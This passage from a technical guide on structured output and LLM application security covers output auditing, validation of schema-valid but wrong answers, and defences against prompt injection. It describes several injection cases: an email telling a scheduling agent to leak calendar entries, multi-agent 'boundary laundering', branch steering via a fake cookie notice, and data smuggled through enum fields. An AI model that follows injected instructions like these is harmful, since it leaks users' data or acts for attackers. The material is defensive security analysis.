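The same guide lists the model's own refusals separately and describes them as standard text responses, but according to Anthropic's guide to structured output, any safety refusal has the stop reason `refusal`. A developer can find out which applies by taking a request that the model refuses in free text but the classifiers allow, sending it with a schema, and checking the stop reason.

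When a classifier stops an answer halfway, the program still receives the first half. If the program acts on each field as it arrives, it may, for example, have opened a ticket before the refusal arrives. Error counts miss refusals in batch processing too, because Anthropic returns them as succeeded results. Anthropic recommends retrying refused requests on another Claude model. That model may not be equally strict, so a developer who does this should test its refusals under the same schema.

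### Auditing the finished answer

An output audit checks what the model wrote, however the attacker obtained it, so the guard doesn't need to predict what a schema and a prompt might produce together. This makes an output audit the most promising check against attacks that a joint audit misses.

The main drawback of checking output is delay. If the service waits for the complete answer before checking it, the program can't use any of the answer until the check is done. If the service checks the answer in parts, the guard has to classify incomplete text. Zhang, Li and colleagues write that OpenAI and Google often leave out output auditing because of delays, cost and false alarms, but OpenAI's `content_filter` signal suggests that the company audits at least some output.

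Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe an Anthropic system that makes such audits more efficient. Its classifiers judge each answer in the context of the whole conversation, because an earlier version that examined outputs in isolation missed some attacks. A lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues report that the complete system uses a fortieth of the computing power of their baseline classifier and refuses 0.05% of production traffic.

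In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got the system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. An attack that succeeded on only a few of the questions would not have met this demanding goal. Anthropic says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defenses. For structured output, the classifier's context should also include the schema, because the question may appear only there.

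Even an auditor that understands text perfectly can't always tell an attack from legitimate work. Zhang, Li and colleagues give the example of a safety team that uses a model to review harmful questions and answers. The team's records can look exactly like the output of a successful attack. An auditor that sees only the text must either block the safety team or let the attack through.

The researchers suggest tracking each token's origin. The engine already has most of this information, because the schema has forced a token whenever the mask permits only one. With a record of forced tokens, the auditor could tell whether a harmful sentence came from the model or the schema. The record would also show that the schema author alone wrote the sentence about the refund policy in the third section. A harmful question in the safety team's schema would still look suspicious, so the provider would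 also need to know something about the customer.

### How many alerts are real?

Every audit sometimes flags harmless material, and the share of alarms that are false depends mostly on how rare attacks are. Suppose a provider audits a million schemas, of which 100 are malicious. The audit catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would then flag 95 malicious schemas and 9,999 harmless ones.

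| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts are real, fewer than one in 100. A person who spent five minutes on each alert would need about 840 hours to review them all. If the provider blocked every flagged schema automatically, it would break the software of 105 honest customers for every attacker it stopped, assuming one schema per customer.

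The general formula for the share of alerts that are real is

share = dπ / [dπ + f(1 − π)]

where d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and π the share of schemas that are malicious. When attacks are this rare, a better detection rate hardly helps. Raising d from 95% to 100% adds five real alerts to more than 10,000. For half of the alerts to be real, the provider would have to lower f from 1% to about 0.0095%, or roughly one harmless schema in 10,500.

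Anthropic's rate of 0.05% suggests what a well-developed system can do, although it comes from conversations rather than schemas. It includes justified refusals, so the false alarm rate can't be much higher. At that rate, the provider in the example would get about 500 false alarms, and 16% of its alerts would be real.

An average false-positive rate can hide large differences between customers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the earlier system wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general test and 26.05% in a harder one. A provider could therefore measure an acceptable average on its own traffic and still wrongly block a quarter of the requests from a chemistry company. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes.

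A second check can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose the provider sends the 10,094 flagged schemas to another guard that has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently. The second guard would flag about 90 malicious schemas and about 100 harmless ones, so nearly half of the remaining alerts would be real. Because it examines only 1% of all schemas, the provider could use a slower, more capable model for it. But the provider would now miss about ten malicious schemas instead of five. In practice, two guards tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

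The example also treats each schema as a separate case, but an attacker can try many. If each of 20 attempts had an independent 5% chance of getting past the first guard, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Over those 20 attempts, the account would probably have set off 18 or 19 alerts. A provider that counts alerts by customer could suspend the account after the first few, even if it can't review every alert.

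## What must a program still check when the output is valid?

A provider's audits look for harmful content. They can't establish whether a refund is for the right amount or whether the customer is entitled to it, because the provider doesn't have the company's order records or rules. The program that receives the answer has to check both, even if the answer matches the schema.

### Four separate properties

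A valid answer isn't necessarily true, harmless or permitted. Suppose the customer from the first section writes that she paid twice for one order and needs the money back today. Each of these answers matches the ticket schema:

```json
{"category": "billing", "priority": "normal", "summary": "Customer wants to cancel her order."}

{"category": "billing", "priority": "normal", "summary": "Customer paid twice. <img src='https://example.com/a.png'>"}

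{"category": "billing", "priority": "high", "summary": "Customer paid twice and needs a refund today."}
```

The first summary is false, because she never mentioned canceling. The second is true but contains an HTML tag that loads an image from an outside server. If the support staff's web page inserts the summary unchanged, the browser will fetch the image, and the server's owner will learn that someone has opened the ticket. The third answer is true and harmless, but if the company reserves high priority for customers with a support contract and she has none, the program has no authority to put her ahead of the others.

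| Property | What the program needs to check it | How far schema enforcement helps |
|---|---|---|
| Right shape | The schema | Almost completely, with some documented gaps |
| True content | The original message and the company's records | It excludes values that could never be right |
| Safe content | Knowledge of where the text will go | A lot for numbers and enums, very little for free text |
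| Authorized action | The user's identity and the company's rules | Only with rules that are the same for every request |

These properties vary independently. If the customer typed the image tag herself, an exact quotation of her message is true but unsafe to display. An answer can also match its source but be false, as when a model accurately copies a forged invoice.

In their guides, OpenAI warns that Structured Outputs can still contain mistakes, and Google advises developers to always validate values and to handle answers that fit the schema but are wrong.

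### How often are valid answers wrong?

Chavan's study of September 2026 compared form and content in the output of five small models. Five of its 14 tasks involved generating JSON, three filling in a given schema, three calling functions, and three extracting data from a business card, a receipt and a log. Chavan ran each task on each model three times, once without enforcement, once with Outlines and once with XGrammar, for 210 runs in total. Enforcement made every answer valid, but not always correct. The table shows the accuracy of the content, where 1 is a perfect score.

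| Model | No enforcement | Outlines | XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.871 | 0.929 | 0.943 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.771 | 0.929 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.777 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 0.929 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Enforcing the format helped most when the format was the only error. Two models had written the receipt's prices as text, and enforcement raised their accuracy on that task from 0 to 1.

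The clearest remaining failure was on a task that needed two function calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. Qwen3-0.6B only ever wrote the search call, which was still valid output because the schema allowed a list with a single call. The model scored 0.2 on this task. Full marks on the other 13 would give its average of 0.943 under XGrammar, so the missing email call seems to account for all the points it lost.

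A schema that required two calls would have forced the model to write a second one, but it couldn't have made that call useful. With XGrammar, Llama-3.2-1B wrote both calls, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still got full marks because Chavan's score for function calls depends on whether the required parameters are present, not on what they contain.

The study probably understates the gap, because Chavan supplied expected answers only for the six extraction and function-calling tasks. The comparison also ignores periods and hyphens, which is sensible for company names. If it treats prices the same way, 4.98 and 498 count as equal.

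Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, tested larger open models on a task closer to a real transaction. Each model turned 300 customer requests into orders for a restaurant with seven menu items. The JSON had to state whether to accept the order, ask the customer a question or reject the order for safety reasons. Li counted an answer as fully correct only if the status, every item, quantity, size and change, and every allergy or diet matched exactly. An answer was unsafe if it accepted an order that should never reach the kitchen, for example because of an allergy or a missing item. These are the results with schema enforcement:

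| Model | Valid | Fully correct | Unsafe acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

One customer asked for no dairy and then for cheese sauce on her fries, and Qwen3 accepted the order. Another ordered two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, and got avocado in both.

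The last column understates how badly Gemma did because it gives a share of all 300 orders, and the model should have turned down or queried only 120 of them. Gemma accepted 125 orders unsafely, including at least 117 of those 120. The strongest model chose the right status 98.7% of the time and accepted no orders unsafely, so most of its errors were in the details.

Enforcement reduced unsafe acceptances in the two smallest models, from 13.3% to 8.3% for Llama and from 45.0% to 41.7% for Gemma. It made no clear difference to the other two. A stricter schema might have caught some errors. For example, Qwen3 accepted pineapple as a burger topping although the menu didn't offer it. With a fixed list of toppings, the model could not have written "pineapple", but it might have picked another topping instead, as in the forced choice between approving and rejecting a refund.

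Commercial models make such mistakes too. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema. GPT-5.4 came first overall. Its answers matched the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were exactly right, and only 46.9% of its answers were right in every field. The best model for each type of source got 83.0% of the values right in ordinary text, 67.2% in text taken from scanned documents and 23.7% in meeting transcripts.

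The strict scoring counts "United States" as wrong where the expected answer is "American". With partial credit for overlapping words, GPT-5.4 scored 86.9%. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning as far as they could, which may have lowered the scores. They work for a company whose own model is in the benchmark, although it ranks sixth. Even if half of the errors were harmless differences in wording, a company that extracts thousands of records a day would still store many wrong values in valid JSON.

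### Comparing an answer with something else

A program can detect some false values without understanding the text. An example in Anthropic's documentation is an invoice for two widgets at $150 each and a $200 setup fee, totaling $500. The program can calculate the total from the other extracted figures and compare it with the extracted total. It can also check that the extracted invoice number appears in the original document. Both tests catch common errors with very little computation, but neither proves that the invoice is genuine.

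A confidence score from the model is much weaker evidence. Another of Anthropic's examples classifies customer feedback and has a numeric field called `confidence`. The model writes this number like any other value, so it isn't the probability that the model gave to the chosen category. Anthropic's service also can't limit a number to the range from 0 to 1. If the model writes confidence as a percentage, a program that accepts every answer above 0.9 will accept an answer with a confidence of 5% as well as one with 95%, because the values are written as 5 and 95.

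### Gaps in the guarantee of form

Structured output does not always have the right shape. An answer that reaches the length limit may stop in the middle of a field. Anthropic marks such an answer with the stop reason `max_tokens` and recommends a retry with a higher limit. OpenAI also marks it as incomplete. But according to OpenAI's example code for JSON mode, if the developer has defined a stop sequence (text that ends the answer when it appears), the API reports a normal finish even though the JSON may be unfinished.

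A developer might use a library that repairs unfinished JSON by adding the missing brackets. The repaired output is risky to use for anything but display. If an invoice has 40 lines and the model's output stops after 25, the repaired version is valid JSON with 15 lines missing.

Anthropic's exception for capitalization can be worse, because the response completes normally and carries no warning. It affects `enum` and `const` values, including in strict tool use. Typically, the first letter after a space changes case. Suppose a tool accepts the actions "Update address" and "Close account", and the program asks an employee for approval if the action is exactly "Close account". If Claude returns "Close Account", the comparison fails and the program skips the approval. If the code that carries out the action ignores case, it then closes the account. The program should match the value to the list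 without regard to case, then use only the list's spelling from that point on. Values without spaces, such as `close_account`, should also reduce the problem.

Maps cause a different kind of silent failure. A map, called a dictionary in Python, is an object whose field names the developer doesn't know in advance. Anthropic's Python and TypeScript libraries send a map as an object with no declared fields, so Claude can only return an empty object. A program that uses either library to request a map from ingredients to allergy warnings will always receive `{}` and may treat this as "no warnings". The Java and Ruby libraries raise an error instead.

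The guarantee also covers only the schema in the request, which may differ from the data type in the receiving program. In OpenAI's TypeScript example, the program parses the JSON and declares the result as type `Solution`, but TypeScript doesn't check that declaration when the program runs. If someone adds a field to the type but not the schema, the code will compile and the field will be missing. OpenAI recommends generating one from the other, or running an automatic check whenever someone edits either.

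### A payment limit that nobody enforces

Numerical limits deserve particular care because they look like security rules. Suppose the company lets its model issue refunds of up to $100 and writes the limit into the schema:

```json
"amount": {"type": "number", "maximum": 100}
```

Anthropic's service can't enforce this limit, or one on the length of a text, so most of its libraries move it into the field's description, like the minimum in the third section:

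```json
"amount": {"type": "number", "description": "{maximum: 100}"}
```

The limit is now only advice to the model, so an amount of 4800 matches the second schema. The result then depends on how the developer sends the request.

| Method | Treatment of the limit | If the model writes 4800 |
|---|---|---|
| A helper that validates responses, such as Python's `parse()` | Moves it to the description and checks the answer against the original | The helper rejects the answer |
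| `transform_schema()` followed by an ordinary request | Moves it to the description | The program receives 4800 |
| An ordinary request with the original schema | The API returns an error | There is no answer |

The second method leaves the limit unenforced unless the program checks it. The third is safe at first, but a developer may delete the limit to get rid of the error. Neither problem is likely to show up in testing, because a model will probably follow the description when requests are ordinary. The program might issue its first large refund when a customer's message contains an instruction to ignore the limit.

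OpenAI and Google list `maximum` as supported, but OpenAI excludes fine-tuned models (those a customer has trained further). So a company that switches vendors or fine-tunes its model may lose a limit that the service used to enforce.

The program should check the refund limit whether or not the schema enforces it, because a schema can't express most of the rule. A schema limits each answer separately, so 60 valid refunds of $100 would cost the company $6,000. A refund also shouldn't exceed what the customer paid, which is recorded in the company's database rather than the schema. These rules are safest in the code that makes the payment, where they apply whichever model, library or employee requested it.

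### Valid text in a web page, database or shell

A text field can hold any text, and whether that text is dangerous depends on where the program sends it. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security flaws, uses the term "improper output handling" for insufficient validation, sanitization and handling of a model's output before the program passes it to other components (*LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*). Users can influence that output through their prompts, so OWASP compares the flaw to giving them indirect access to those components.

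| Destination | What the text could do | How to handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Run a script or load outside content | Escape it for HTML |
| Link | Run a script or lead to a hostile site | Keep it in its own field and check its type and site |
| Database query | Change what the query does | Fix the query in code and pass the text as a parameter |
| Shell (the system's command line) | Start another command | Fix the command in code and pass the text as a separate argument, without a shell |
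| File path | Reach files outside the intended folder | Let the program choose the path |
| Email template | Add a phishing link or active content | Escape it for the email's format |

Escaping text for HTML means replacing characters such as `<` with codes that the browser displays as ordinary characters. JSON's own escaping instead protects quotation marks and backslashes, and the program removes it when parsing the answer.

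Eric (2026), in *輸出端防禦* ("Output Defense"), tested this with a small Gemma model on his own computer. He gave the model five ordinary texts about an event and five with an instruction to add HTML. Four of the five answers to the second group matched the schema, and all four became active HTML when he inserted them directly into a page. When his program reviewed the answers first, none of the four reached the page. The fifth answer wasn't valid JSON, although the request included a schema, so a program should handle parsing errors even with schema enforcement on.

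The review rejected the four valid answers, and the fifth had already failed to parse, so none reached the program's next step, escaping. Eric tested escaping with fixed examples, including a script tag that passed the review because it contained neither a web address nor the secret text he was looking for. Escaping turned the tag into harmless text. Ten answers from one model can't show how often such attacks succeed, and Eric doesn't claim a general rate.

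When an application queries a database, the developer has to write the query and let the model supply only values. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks a chatbot to delete all the tables, the model writes the query and the application runs it. Passing values as parameters would not prevent this, because the whole query comes from the model. If the model also chooses column names, the program has to compare them with a list of permitted columns, because column names can't be parameters. This applies to the filter condition in OpenAI's database example.

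None of these flaws is new. MITRE, which maintains a standard catalog of software weaknesses, has an entry for improper validation of AI output, *CWE-1426*, but it advises analysts to look first for an older root cause, such as command injection. Programmers have known for decades how to handle untrusted input, and they need to treat a model's output the same way.

In September, OWASP (2026) announced a new edition of its top ten security risks for LLM applications. Improper output handling is now last on the list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Excessive agency, the risk of giving a model too much power to act, rose to third as applications gave models more tools, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The two risks often occur together, since unchecked text does more damage when the component that receives it has broad permissions.

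Text can also do harm by leaving the application. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026), a November report for the security company Quarkslab, concludes that an application must filter the text it sends out, because instructions in the prompt do not limit what the model discloses.

### The order of checks

Li recommends strict output, then a check against the business catalog and safety policy, and a log of the output together with the verdict. If a check fails, the program should stop or ask for clarification and should not repair safety-critical fields by itself. With the gaps described above, a receiving program should proceed in this order:

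1. Read the completion status. Stop if the service reports a refusal, a filtered answer or a length limit.
2. Parse the JSON and validate it against the original schema, including every limit that a library has removed. Replace enum values with the spelling in the list.
3. Compare the values with the source text and the company's records.
4. Check that the user who made the request may perform this action. The model's own account often has wider permissions than the user, so the program should go by the user's.
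5. Escape the text or pass it as a parameter at the point of use. If the program escapes it earlier, the comparisons in step 3 may fail, and the escaping may not suit the destination.

The program should log the answer and the result of each check. Suppose a customer paid $48 for an order, the limit for automatic refunds is $100, and the model has approved a refund. The table shows what each check would catch.

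| The model's answer | Check that catches the problem |
|---|---|
| Stops after `"amount": 4`, before the model could write the 8 | Completion status |
| Gives an amount of 480 | Original schema, because the limit is 100 |
| Gives an amount of 80 | Company records, because the customer paid 48 |
| Gives an amount of 48, but the request came from another customer's account | The user's permissions |
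| Gives an amount of 48 to the right customer, with an HTML tag in the note | Escaping, which displays the tag as text |

The program can pay the refund in the last case. In the first case, a library that repairs JSON would have produced a valid refund of $4, which is below the limit and no more than the customer paid.

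## Can restricted field types contain injected instructions?

Many agents give text from an email or a web page to a model that can also call tools, so a prompt injection in the text can lead to harmful tool calls. The program's later checks will catch only some of these calls. Developers can use a schema to keep the text away from the model that has the tools. One model reads the untrusted text and may return only values of restricted types. A second model, which has the tools, receives those values but never the text.

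### Two models and a controller

The separation goes back to *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools, and the design assumes that an attacker may take control of it at any moment. Ordinary software, the controller, runs both models and passes data between them. It stores the quarantined model's free text under a name such as `$VAR2` and passes only the name to the privileged model, which can then instruct the controller to display the text to the user.

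Willison allowed one exception, for a quarantined model that only sorts text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it on. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) turns this exception into a full design. It lets integers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and enums pass to the privileged model, as well as objects and short lists made of these. The vendor's structured output feature enforces the types. Free text is withheld or replaced with a name that refers to it, as in Willison's design.

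The developer wrote every word in the enum, so an attacker who completely controls the quarantined model can only choose among those words. This protection doesn't depend on either model recognizing an attack.

### The path of one email

One of the agents that Jacob and colleagues built arranges meetings by email. Suppose a supplier replies that Friday at 15:00 suits him, and adds an instruction to send him the user's other appointments. The email then takes this path:

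1. The program gives the email thread to the quarantined model, which has no tools and no access to the calendar.
2. The quarantined model fills in two fields. `suggested_time_list` accepts only time slots from a fixed list, and `meeting_description` accepts any text.
3. The program passes `["Friday 15:00"]` to the privileged model and stores the description under a name.
4. The privileged model compares the slot with the user's calendar and chooses one of two actions, `reply` or `end`.
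5. If it chooses `reply`, a separate model that has not read the thread writes an email proposing other times. If it chooses `end`, the program adds the meeting to the calendar and inserts the stored description.

The supplier's instruction reaches a model in step 1, and that model may well follow it, but it can only return different times or a different description. In the researchers' test of 100 email threads with GPT-4o, an ordinary agent leaked private calendar entries in 63% of them. The separated agent leaked none and arranged meetings just as well.

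Step 5 leaves a gap, though. The supplier's text is now in the calendar, which the privileged model reads for its next task. If the model also reads the event descriptions, the instruction reaches it then. The tests ran each thread separately, so they could not have revealed this. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests a suitable fix for a similar booking agent, which is to deny it access to event descriptions when it looks for free slots.

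### How much can a field carry?

The number of different answers a schema permits limits how much an attacker can send through it. The log₂ rule for a single field, from the third section, also holds for a whole answer: *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) gives the capacity of a noiseless channel with N possible outputs as log₂ N bits. A field with eight permitted values carries 3 bits. Ten such fields allow 8¹⁰ combinations, about a billion, and carry 30 bits. A text of 200 characters, each one of the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, allows 95²⁰⁰ combinations:

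200 × log₂ 95 ≈ 200 × 6.57 ≈ 1,314 bits

| What the schema permits | Capacity |
|---|---|
| One true-or-false value | 1 bit |
| One enum with 8 values | 3 bits |
| Ten enums with 8 values each | 30 bits |
| Up to 5 meeting times out of 63 | About 30 bits |
| A whole number with up to 60 digits | About 199 bits |
| Free text of 200 characters | About 1,314 bits |
| A list of 438 values from an enum with 8 | 1,314 bits |

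The meeting times are one-hour slots from 8:00 to 17:00 on seven days, as in the calendar test, and the cap of five is an assumption. Thirty bits can encode four or five characters of free text. Ordinary English is much more predictable than random characters, so a 200-character English message carries far less than 1,314 bits, but it is still easily long enough to contain an instruction.

A list needs a maximum length. Each extra element adds 3 bits, as the last row shows, so a list without a maximum could carry an unlimited amount of information. The privileged model would have to decode the list before it could follow a message hidden in it, but a capable model might do that if, for example, the numbers looked like character codes. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to prevent such decoding attacks.

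Developers should also limit the range of integers. The researchers' table of safe types includes integers of any size, on the grounds that a number can't express a command, but a 60-digit number can encode about 30 characters. Anthropic's service can't enforce a range limit, so the program has to check the number or use an enum of permitted numbers.

A schema can also leave less obvious openings for text. If it permits undeclared fields, the quarantined model can write any text as a field name. Short strings are risky too. For a coding assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest converting outside documentation into a bare list of functions, with each name limited to, say, 30 characters. They think an injection is unlikely to survive this, but they don't rule it out. A 30-character name made of letters, digits and underscores can carry about 179 bits and spell out a short command.

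Refusals can bypass the schema, because OpenAI and Anthropic both let a refusal break the format. Error messages may also quote the output that failed to parse. If the program forwards either text to the privileged model to decide what to do next, the attacker has a free-text channel again. The program should replace both with a fixed code such as `failed`. Similarly, in *SPA*, a 2026 design for agents that keep data between requests, the API holds each answer from the quarantined model to a schema, and the model is instructed to use the schema's own way of reporting failure, if it has one.

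Restricted fields limit how much data a single answer can leak, as well as how much of an instruction it can carry, but the limit doesn't hold across many answers. Ten fields with eight possible values each hold 30 bits. A six-digit security code takes about 20, so one answer could leak it if the quarantined model has access to the code and the attacker can see the result. A hundred answers could carry 3,000 bits. The quarantined model should therefore receive the untrusted text and as little else as possible.

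In *Safety in building agents*, OpenAI recommends that developers use enums, fixed schemas and required field names between an agent's steps, and says these eliminate the free-form channels that attackers could use to smuggle instructions or data. Enums do eliminate such channels, but a fixed schema with required names can still contain a text field. OpenAI adds that structured outputs and isolation greatly reduce the risk but do not fully remove it, and recommends that users continue to approve tool calls.

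### What the tests show

Jacob and colleagues tested two agents besides the calendar assistant. One shops online, where sellers' rivals can plant instructions in product reviews. The other fixes software bugs, and anyone can write a bug report.

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, separated | Attacks succeeded, undefended | Attacks succeeded, separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
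| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros are less surprising than they look because the design is supposed to rule out injected instructions however they are worded. A test with a fixed attack text therefore mainly confirms that the researchers implemented the design correctly.

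The completion rates help show when the approach is practical. For shopping, the quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. This loses very little information that matters for the purchase. The program then takes the median of each score, so one malicious review among five can shift the result only slightly, or not at all.

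A bug report is harder to reduce to fixed types. The quarantined model returned a category of bug, the expected size of the repair, and a list of suspicious places in the code, each with a file number and line numbers. A planning model used these to draft three repair plans. A quarantined judge, which had read the bug report, picked one by returning its number, which carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. The agent still lost about a third of the repairs it could make without protection. The researchers attribute the loss to the explanations in bug reports, which often matter for the repair but don't fit in an enum.

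Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), combines typed answers with labels that track where data came from and who may see it. A policy engine uses these labels to decide whether to allow a tool call. The system stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks. It completed 8% more tasks on average with GPT-4o than a basic agent under the same strict policies, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. But when the researchers switched the policies off, practical attacks became possible against every design they compared, including FIDES, so the typed answers alone did not provide the protection.

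### When the value has to be text

Some values can't come from a fixed list. In an example from the paper that introduced CaMeL, a 2025 Google DeepMind system, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. The quarantined model has to extract Bob's address and the document's name from the meeting notes, and an instruction in the notes could make it return an attacker's address in place of Bob's. The document would then go to the attacker, even though the privileged model never read the notes.

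Restricting a field to email addresses doesn't stop an attacker from supplying their own address. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) shows a program in which CaMeL's quarantined model must return a value of type `EmailStr`, and the attacker's address is a valid value of that type.

CaMeL addresses this by tracking the value's origin. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before any model reads the notes. A special interpreter runs the program and records the source of each value. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the address against a policy, such as one that allows only recipients the user already trusts. If the address fails the check, the interpreter can ask the user for approval.

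The CaMeL researchers acknowledge that writing and maintaining these policies is a burden. They also worry that users who see too many requests for approval will start to accept them all. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticizes the use of a restricted form of Python for the programs, because features such as exceptions make it hard to establish in advance how data will flow. It recommends a simpler language designed for security.

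CaMeL protects a single agent, but in many systems one agent now delegates work to others. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that the protection can fail when one agent writes to another. In their example, a user asks for a summary of job applications to be sent on Slack. A database agent fetches the applications, one of which contains an injected instruction. The coordinating agent never shows this text to its planning model, but it inserts the summary into a sentence addressed to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats the whole sentence as its user's request and emails the applicants' data to an outsider.

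Each of the three agents worked as designed, but untrusted data became a trusted instruction when it passed between them in a free-text message. The researchers call this boundary laundering, and they prove that it can happen in any such system with at least two agents and one untrusted source, if the agents can pass on what their tools return.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into an instruction and data. The interpreter rejects the instruction if any part of it depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model never receives the data. The researchers compared the designs on 949 attacks per model, using a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

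| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

The middle column represents about nine successful attacks in almost 5,000, and all nine crossed from one agent to another in free text. Zero successes in 949 attempts are consistent with a true rate of up to 0.4%, at the 95% confidence level. The researchers ran CaMeL without any security policies, so these figures measure protection against new actions. A policy would be needed to stop a false address in an email that the user asked for.

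### Wrong values that the schema permits

An attacker who can't add an instruction can still try to get a wrong value accepted. Suppose the refund program asks a quarantined model whether the customer qualifies and accepts only true or false as the answer. The field carries a single bit, but that bit decides whether the company pays. The amount an attacker can communicate through a field is therefore a poor measure of the damage they can do.

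Researchers who study agents that operate a computer through its screen call this branch steering. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a privileged model writes a complete plan in advance, with branches for different situations. A quarantined model then looks at the screen and answers questions, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, or returns the position of a button. The researchers hid a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The quarantined model returned the notice's coordinates, which were valid numbers, and the agent clicked there and landed on the attacker's site. The plan already included dismissing a cookie notice, so the attacker didn't need to add a step.

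*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) distinguishes control-flow integrity from data-flow integrity. An agent has control-flow integrity if it carries out only actions in the approved plan. It has data-flow integrity if untrusted data cannot determine which approved branch the agent takes or set the security-critical details of an action. Restricted field types help greatly with control-flow integrity but much less with data-flow integrity.

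The distinction between instructions and false information matters more as attackers change their methods. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible lies. A customer can falsely claim that her parcel never arrived without giving the model any instruction.

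Restricting what a model can return can limit the harm from an injected instruction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that collects a month's invoices, using a separate model to read each file and return only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can trick the model into answering yes, but the attacker could do the same with a real invoice. The file can't affect the other files or make the assistant send them elsewhere. Similarly, a job applicant can inflate his own score but can't lower anyone else's. Jacob and colleagues go further and treat misleading information as a separate problem from prompt injection, although they list it as a limitation.

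This reply works as long as each untrusted text affects only its own entry and the attacker gains little from a false value. It doesn't cover the refund example, where one false value releases money. There the developer should use the quarantined model to classify what the customer claims, not to decide what she is entitled to. An enum could offer "paid twice", "never arrived" and "damaged", and the program could then check the claim against its payment and delivery records. The attacker can still make the model select a false claim, but the claim alone no longer triggers a payment.

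For screen-based agents, Foerster and colleagues tried checking the quarantined model's answer against the web page's code and asking a second model to confirm it. They also devised an attack on each check. They expect any defense against false values in such agents to remain probabilistic, because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could test.

### What the separation costs

Some tasks can't be planned without first reading the data. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete today's tasks in a to-do app. The right actions depend on the contents of the list, so a planner with no information about those contents can't choose them. Typed answers help if the developer can foresee the kinds of task. If the list describes steps that nobody anticipated, the agent has to read untrusted text to complete the tasks.

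Performance falls even on foreseeable tasks. CaMeL's planning model writes code to process a tool's result before seeing any result, so it needs an exact description of the format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to every tool. Even with them, on a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The loss was larger for screen-based agents, where Foerster and colleagues' design kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models, although it improved some small open models by up to 19%.

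The defenders answer that better models write better plans, and the smaller losses for stronger models support this. But stronger models also resist injection better without help. In the multi-agent test, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even before the researchers added protection. By that benchmark alone, a developer who added the protection would complete fewer tasks for no measurable benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against this conclusion because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model, and large tests in which people kept changing their attacks found some that worked against every frontier model.

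Separation is therefore most justified when a successful attack would do serious damage and the task fits into fixed types, as with calendar slots and review scores. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a medical chatbot. They argue that if constrained decoding turns a patient's description into a record of symptoms without open-ended text, the record can't contain an injection. That would protect the model that later explains the diagnosis, but a patient whose symptom isn't on the list would get a less accurate record. The schema needs at least an "other" value, so that the program can send those cases to a doctor.

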